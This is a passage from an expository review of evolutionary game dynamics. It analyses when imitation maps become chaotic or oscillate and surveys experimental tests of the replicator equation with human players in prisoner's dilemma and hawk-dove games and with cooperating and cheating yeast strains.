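Within the usual range the left side is at most 1/2. Along the line S = T, stability ends at about 4.56. Pandit and colleagues find chaos close to S = 8 and T = 9, where the share is close to leaving the interval from 0 to 1. Vilone and colleagues report chaos in the snowdrift game, also known as Chicken, while Pandit and colleagues find none. Much of the difference comes from how they define the game. Vilone and colleagues include every game with S above 0 and T above 1, whereas Pandit and colleagues also require S to be below 1. Under that restriction the left side is always smaller than S, so it cannot reach 2. Multiplying all payoffs by a large factor, such as 25, produces chaos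 even in those games, because it works like a longer time step.

For some payoffs the map produces shares below 0 or above 1. Vilone and colleagues call chaos of this kind unphysical, but they argue that it still matters because one cannot predict whether the population will end with only cooperators or only defectors. Their argument is doubtful because a share below 0 means that more people have left a strategy than were using it, so the map has stopped describing imitation before it reaches either outcome.

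### How large a step can imitators take?

A similar objection applies to the imitation map even where all the shares are valid. The following calculation is not in Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's paper. Suppose that in every step each person samples one other person and copies them with probability δ × payoff gap. The largest gap in their game is the larger of p and 1 - p, which is at least 1/2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, δ can be at most 2. But p becomes unstable only when δ exceeds 2/(p(1 - p)), which is at least 8. Each step covers a fraction δx(1 - x) of the distance to p, which is at most one half, so the population cannot overshoot p.

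Falniowski and Mertikopoulos allow longer steps because they require only that no strategy lose more users than it has. For a step to be long enough to be unstable at p = 0.45, a person would have to compare themselves with at least five others in turn, using the payoffs from the start of the step. This might happen if news about payoffs comes out once a season and people talk to each other every week, but not if people make only one comparison per round.

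In *Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games*, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021) reach the same conclusion from the Wright-Fisher process, a standard biological model in which a whole generation reproduces at once and dies. Each member of the next generation draws a parent at random from the present one and uses the parent's strategy. If the chance of drawing an A-user is x f_A/F, the share of A-users in the next generation of a very large population is also x f_A/F, which is the reproduction map with fitness in place of 1 + δ × fitness. If the chance is instead x + x(1 - x)D/Δ, where Δ is the largest possible size of D, the result is the imitation map. Dividing by Δ keeps the chance between 0 and 1, and they prove that the map then has no cycles or chaos in any two-strategy game. They write that it is an open question whether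 some process of births and deaths leads to the chaotic version.

Imitators who make one comparison each can destabilise the mixture if they react more sharply to small gaps. Under the Fermi rule, the copying probability never exceeds 1, however large β is. If everybody compares average payoffs at once, the next share is x + x(1 - x) tanh(βD/2), and p is unstable when β exceeds 4/(p(1 - p)). For p = 0.45, this threshold is 16.2. At that value, a person copies someone who earns 0.1 more with a probability of about 83 percent. Simultaneous imitation can therefore produce cycles in this game, but not if the probability of copying is proportional to the gap.

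If people compare the results of single games and always copy whoever did better, luck again prevents overshooting, because the chance of being ahead changes only gradually with x. If p is below 1/2, A-users are ahead with probability (1 - x)² and B-users with probability x. The population settles at x = 0.38, and deviations shrink by about half in each step.

### All at once or one at a time

Most real populations fall somewhere between everybody revising together and one person revising at a time. If a random fraction q of the population revises in each step, the change in x is q times as large as when everybody revises, and under the Fermi rule the mixture is stable as long as qβ is below 4/(p(1 - p)). With β = 50 and p = 0.45, the population oscillates if everybody revises together and settles if fewer than 32 percent do. Taking turns helps the population settle because each person sees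 payoffs that already reflect earlier switches.

At the other extreme, one person revises at a time, so q is 1/M in a population of M people. However abruptly people react, the oscillation then shrinks as M grows. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, show this for people who always copy the strategy of the highest earner. Their populations contain several types of people, who earn different payoffs from the same strategy. A finite population may never settle, since the highest earner may use A at one moment and B at the next. In simulations with six types and between 40 and 320 people, the long-run range of x narrowed as the population grew, and Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that it shrinks to zero as M goes to infinity. If everyone applied the same rule at the same moment, the whole population would adopt one strategy in a single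 step, whatever its size, and would keep it because there would be no other strategy to copy.

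## What experiments with people and microbes show

The replicator equation can misdescribe a real population because its members don't copy one another as the derivation assumes, or because the population as a whole doesn't change as the equation predicts. Each possibility needs its own test, because many rules other than proportional imitation lead to the same rest points. Finding that a population settles at the predicted mixture is therefore weak evidence about how its members choose.

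### Whether people copy those who earn more

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 German biology students in groups of 16 and had each of them play a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours on a virtual grid. Two cooperators earned 0.30 euros each, and two defectors earned 0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each student chose once per round whether to cooperate or defect in all four games, then saw what the four neighbours had chosen and earned. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds, and ten groups got new ones every round.

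The simplest imitation rule is to copy the highest earner one can see, including oneself. In the groups with fixed neighbours, only 62 percent of the first decisions fitted this rule. The share that did not fit fell by about 4 percent of its value each round, from 38 percent to about 16 percent at the end. These figures overstate imitation, because a person choosing between two strategies at random would match the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore simulated players who choose at random with a probability that falls from 0.76 to about 0.31 and otherwise copy the best earner. The simulated decline in cooperation did not differ significantly from the real one, which started from 70 percent.

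The clearest evidence that people don't only imitate comes from students whose four neighbours all made the same choice as they did, leaving nobody different to copy. Defectors in this position switched 25 percent of the time (in 1,400 cases) and cooperators 28 percent (in only 45). In the equation these switches count as mutation, at a rate far above what most models assume. If switching a quarter of the time means choosing at random half the time, μ is 0.5 in the equation with mutation given earlier. If people always copy a defector they meet the rest of the time, cooperation would settle at 29 percent instead of dying out.

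Students who had a neighbour with the other strategy switched more often the more the best of those neighbours had earned. A Fermi curve fitted to these decisions has β = 1.20, with an error of 0.25. If the unit is the euro, a student would switch with probability 0.65 when that neighbour was 0.50 ahead and 0.87 at the largest possible gap, 1.60. The replicator equation depends on the difference between the probability of copying someone who is ahead by a given amount and the probability of copying someone who is behind by the same amount. That difference is 0.29 at 0.50 euros and 0.74 at 1.60, where it would be 0.93 if it were strictly proportional to the gap. The response is therefore close to proportional for small gaps and flattens for large ones.

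A second, more important departure is that the curves for cooperators and defectors differ when fitted separately. At equal payoffs, a cooperator switches with probability 0.53 and a defector with probability 0.31. If those curves held in general, a mixture in which both strategies earned the same would drift towards defection instead of being a rest point.

The experiment doesn't show why, though. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators usually see defectors earning more, so a student who has worked out that defecting earns more looks just like an imitator. Some students may also have followed the crowd. Students were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours cooperated, which is when defecting earns the most, although even then fewer than half did. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed individual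 decisions from an experiment with the same design. They conclude that people revise their choices in much the same way whether or not their neighbours change, and that this way of revising does not promote cooperation in networks.

*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* models players who ignore other people's payoffs and judge their own against an aspiration level, as an alternative to the usual evolutionary rules. The model would also make sense of the lone switchers, since a defector among defectors earned only 0.40 euros a round and may have been dissatisfied.

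Schlag's dissatisfied imitators also look only at their own payoff, but they then copy somebody, which leads to the replicator equation. If they simply try the other strategy instead, the flows are

x' = (1 - x)(U - f_B)/R - x(U - f_A)/R,

where U is again the highest possible payoff and R the range of payoffs. The factor x(1 - x) is gone. Absent strategies reappear by themselves, and when both strategies earn the same amount below U, the population moves towards an even split.

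*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* suggests that experimenters tell the two kinds of rule apart by controlling what players can learn about one another, or by recording what players ask to see. Imitators need to know other players' payoffs, while players who go by their own aspirations do not.

Other evidence favours imitation. Mohlin, Ostling and Wang studied a game in which the winner is whoever picks the lowest number that nobody else has picked. They argue that standard models of learning from beliefs or from one's own rewards could not explain how play changed, but that a model in which people imitate winning numbers and numbers close to them could. The imitation model also worked on laboratory data from a smaller version of the game and on three other winner-takes-all games. However, these games are a poor guide to two-strategy games in which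 everybody earns something, because they have many strategies and only one player wins each round, so players can usefully do little except imitate winners.

### Hawks and doves in one population and in two

In hawk-dove, the equation predicts that a single population will settle at a mixture, while two populations that play only each other will split into one of hawks and one of doves. These predictions do not depend on the details of imitation. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested both predictions on the same people in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*. Two hawks earned 0 each, two doves earned 9 each, and when a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove 3. With x as the share of hawks, D(x) = 6 - 9x, so the predicted mixture is two thirds hawks.

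The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, during which players could switch strategy at any moment and saw their earnings change at once. Everyone played everyone else in ten of the periods, while in the other ten each half of the group played only the other half. Nobody learned which arrangement was in force, and the payoffs and the screen were the same under both.

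In the single population, the share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. The share differed between the two halves by about 0.21 on average, which is what chance would produce if 12 people, two thirds of them hawks, were split in half. With two populations, the difference grew steadily to about 0.60 by the end of a period. The players moved towards an outcome in which one half earns 15 and the other 3, although nobody had told them that anything had changed.

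Earlier tests gave much less clear results. Oprea and colleagues mention one by Friedman in which everyone chose simultaneously, for only 10 to 16 rounds per game. With two populations, play ended within one player of the predicted split in 14 percent of cases. In continuous play, people have far more chances to revise their choices, and they revise one at a time, as the equation assumes.

This is stronger evidence that the sign of D determines which strategy spreads than it is for the replicator equation itself. Any rule under which the strategy with the higher payoff spreads makes the same two predictions. To distinguish the replicator equation from the other rules, Oprea and colleagues tested how the starting state affects which half becomes the hawks. Under the replicator equation, it is always the half with more hawks at the start, whereas under the broader class of rules, the starting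 state determines this only if one half starts with more than two thirds hawks and the other with less.

The computer assigned everyone a random strategy at the start of each period, which provided 58 usable tests. The starting shares made a clear difference when one half of the players began with more than two thirds hawks and the other with fewer. The half that began with more hawks became the hawks about 90 percent of the time if it had also done so in the previous period, and about 50 percent of the time if the other half had. When both halves started on the same side of two thirds, the starting shares had no detectable effect, and the previous outcome usually recurred. So the starting shares do not determine the outcome by themselves. Either people remember their roles or one half happens to contain more aggressive players, and the equation accounts for neither.

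Individual behaviour was noisier than average behaviour. In the single population, only about 60 percent of players were using the strategy with the higher payoff at any moment, but the two payoffs are almost equal at the mixture, so choosing the worse strategy made little difference. With two populations, the gap in payoffs grew and the share of players using the better strategy rose to about 80 percent. Oprea and colleagues also saw a burst of hawk play early in the two-population periods, which they find hard to explain by evolutionary dynamics and compare to a vendetta.

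### Populations that partly overlap

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, filled in the range between the two arrangements. Every player meets the other population with weight κ and their own with weight 1 - κ. With the same payoffs, the advantage of hawks in the first population is

6 - 9[(1 - κ)x + κy],

where x and y are the shares of hawks in the two populations. In the second population x and y change places. Subtracting one advantage from the other shows that the gap between the two log-odds changes at the rate 9(2κ - 1)(x - y). An initial difference therefore shrinks if κ is below 1/2 and grows if it is above. Once the first population consists only of hawks, a rare hawk among the doves of the second has an advantage of 6 - 9κ. For κ between 1/2 and 2/3 this is positive, so the second population keeps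 some hawks.

In six sessions, 144 people played at six values of κ for 210 seconds each. The table compares the predicted gap between the two shares of hawks with the observed gap in the last minute of play.

| κ | Predicted shares of hawks | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 2/3 in both | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
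| 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.45 in one session, 0.70 to 0.95 in the others |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The bifurcation appears, but it is blurred, and the populations split least reliably at κ = 0.6. The gap between them widened significantly from κ = 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8, with p = 0.031 in each case, the smallest value this test can give with six sessions. The replicator equation may account for part of the blur. Near the mixture, a small difference between the populations grows at the rate 2(2κ - 1), which is five times slower at κ = 0.6 than at κ = 1. At κ = 0.6, a little random experimentation is therefore enough to stop the growth. If the mutation term is added to proportional imitation, with payoffs ranging from 0 to 15, random choice in about 2 percent of revisions would keep the two populations together at κ = 0.6, compared with about 12 percent at κ = 1.

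Where both populations should have mixed, there were fewer hawks than predicted, a bias that Oprea and colleagues had not found with the same payoffs. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) explains the deviations with a different model, in which people choose the better reply but make errors. Errors pull the share of hawks from two thirds towards one half and leave some hawks among the doves, and both effects appear in the data. But mutation has the same effects in the replicator equation, so we cannot tell from them whether people were imitating or calculating.

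The experiment's design makes it more plausible that players calculated than that they copied more successful players. They saw the payoff matrices, the share of hawks in each population and their own earnings, but not other players' earnings, so they could hardly have known whom to copy. The populations still moved roughly to where the replicator equation predicts.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the design to 48 coupled games covering every two-strategy type. The theory distinguishes ten regions with different sets of attractors, and the observations largely agreed with it, again with systematic deviations. Not every plausible revision rule predicts that two populations will split. In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) model people who revise their strategies using small samples, and two separate populations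 can then remain mixed.

### The equation against models of learning

*A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data* (Cheung and Friedman, 1998) tests replicator dynamics against belief learning by comparing whole paths of play rather than only outcomes. In belief learning, players expect opponents to go on behaving roughly as they have and lean towards the better reply. The data come from more than 100 runs of two-strategy games, played in 18 sessions with 8 to 16 players each. Every game had a single, mixed equilibrium, and each run lasted at least ten rounds.

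Cheung and Friedman gave the learning model and the replicator equation the same number of free parameters. This meant leaving out differences between individuals and between treatments, which they knew to be important in the learning model. The learning model still described these players' round-to-round changes better than the replicator equation did, narrowly for one population and by a wide margin for two. The comparison does not show that people never imitate.

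The prediction fails when the same two people keep meeting. In Friedman and Oprea (2012), *A Continuous Dilemma*, pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time and could switch strategies whenever they liked. Defection dominates in that game, so cooperators should vanish, yet cooperation rates were very high. The equation assumes that a player's choice doesn't affect whom they meet or what those people do next, but in a fixed pair a defector can expect the partner to defect within moments. The experiment therefore shows a limit on where the equation applies, but provides little evidence about how well it predicts behavior in large populations.

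### Yeast that share and yeast that cheat

A microbial cell inherits its strategy rather than choosing it, so experiments with microbes only need to test how fitness depends on the state of the population.

Baker's yeast grows best on simple sugars, which it can get by splitting sucrose with the enzyme invertase. The reaction happens outside the cell's membrane, so about 99 percent of the simple sugars drift away to other cells. Making invertase uses resources, and a cheating strain that lacks the gene for it can live off the sugars that cooperating cells produce. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) let cooperating and cheating strains compete, and in most cases the population converged to a mixture of the two.

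Such a mixture requires D to change sign. It is not obvious why it should, because the producer's privilege, the 1 percent it keeps, is the same however many other producers there are. Let x be the share of producers, and suppose first that growth is proportional to the sugar a cell gets. A producer gets 0.01 + 0.99x and pays a cost c, and a cheat gets 0.99x, so D is 0.01 - c at every x and one strain takes over. Now let growth rise only with the square root of the sugar. Then

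D(x) = √(0.01 + 0.99x) - √(0.99x) - c.

At x = 0, D is 0.1 - c, and it falls as x rises. For c = 0.02, a value at which cheats would win under proportional growth, D is zero at about x = 0.058, and the two strains coexist with 6 percent producers. They coexist because a small private supply of sugar greatly speeds the growth of a starving cell but barely affects a well-fed one. The square root and the value of c are made up for illustration.

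The yeast data fit both a snowdrift game between pairs and a public goods game with nonlinear benefits. The equilibrium mixture alone is not enough to tell them apart, because it shows only where D crosses zero, and a straight line and a curve can cross zero at the same share. That requires measuring the growth of both strains at many shares.

Perhaps neither simple game is quite right. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found conditions under which a mixed yeast population does better than one made up entirely of producers. That could not happen in a game where each additional producer always benefits the group.

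### When density changes too

Earlier yeast experiments started every growth cycle at the same density, so x was the only variable. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let density vary. Each day they diluted every culture 667-fold into fresh medium, so a culture that grew poorly started the next day sparser. They followed 60 cultures for five days, about 50 generations, starting from different densities and shares of producers. They followed another 60, which began near the equilibrium, for eight days. The two strains glowed in different colours, so a machine could count the cells of each.

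On a plot of density against the share of producers, the surviving cultures spiralled towards a mixture with 8.6 percent producers. Along a spiral, the share passes through the same value both while rising and while falling, which cannot happen under a single equation for x. Producers do better in sparse cultures, because little sugar is available beyond what each cell keeps. As producers multiply, sugar accumulates and the cheats begin to do better. Hauert and colleagues' ecological public goods games predict spirals of this kind.

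Cultures that started too sparse died out, and the share of producers in them rose as they shrank, just as the fitter type's share rose in the earlier disease example.

The mixture was almost as dense as a culture of producers alone, at 57,800 cells per microlitre against 59,600, but it was much more fragile. When Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures 32,000-fold for a single day, all six cultures of pure producers recovered, but all six mixtures went extinct. Only one of six mixtures survived when the daily dilution jumped from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, whereas all six survived when it rose in two steps, with an intermediate stage of 1,333-fold. Because x and density can both change, a population can follow its equilibrium when conditions change gradually, but a sudden change can leave it in the basin of attraction of extinction.

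Sanchez and Gore's own model reproduces all this, but it assumes its key feature, which is that both strains start growing faster once the density of producers passes a threshold. They had measured how producers' growth varies with density, and they found that a smoother transition gave very similar results. The spirals are therefore good evidence that density and share drive each other, but much weaker evidence for any particular formula. The spirals closed in on a point, without the lasting oscillations that some models with changing density allow.

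Density has a similar influence in another yeast. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes cells that form clusters, which sink faster, and single cells that attach to the clusters and sink with them without helping to build them. At high density, the single cells often meet clusters and benefit from them. At low density, they seldom do and struggle to persist, although they grow faster on their own. The mixture thus depends on density as well as on the proportions of the two types.

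In bacteria, the same feedback can help cooperators. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered a community in which some cells make a shared compound that protects against a lethal stress. Cheats spread and the population crashed, but the crash could help cooperation recover. This recovery required the compound to be essential and the cells to be limited in how they were distributed in space, so the replicator equation, which assumes random mixing, does not cover this case either.
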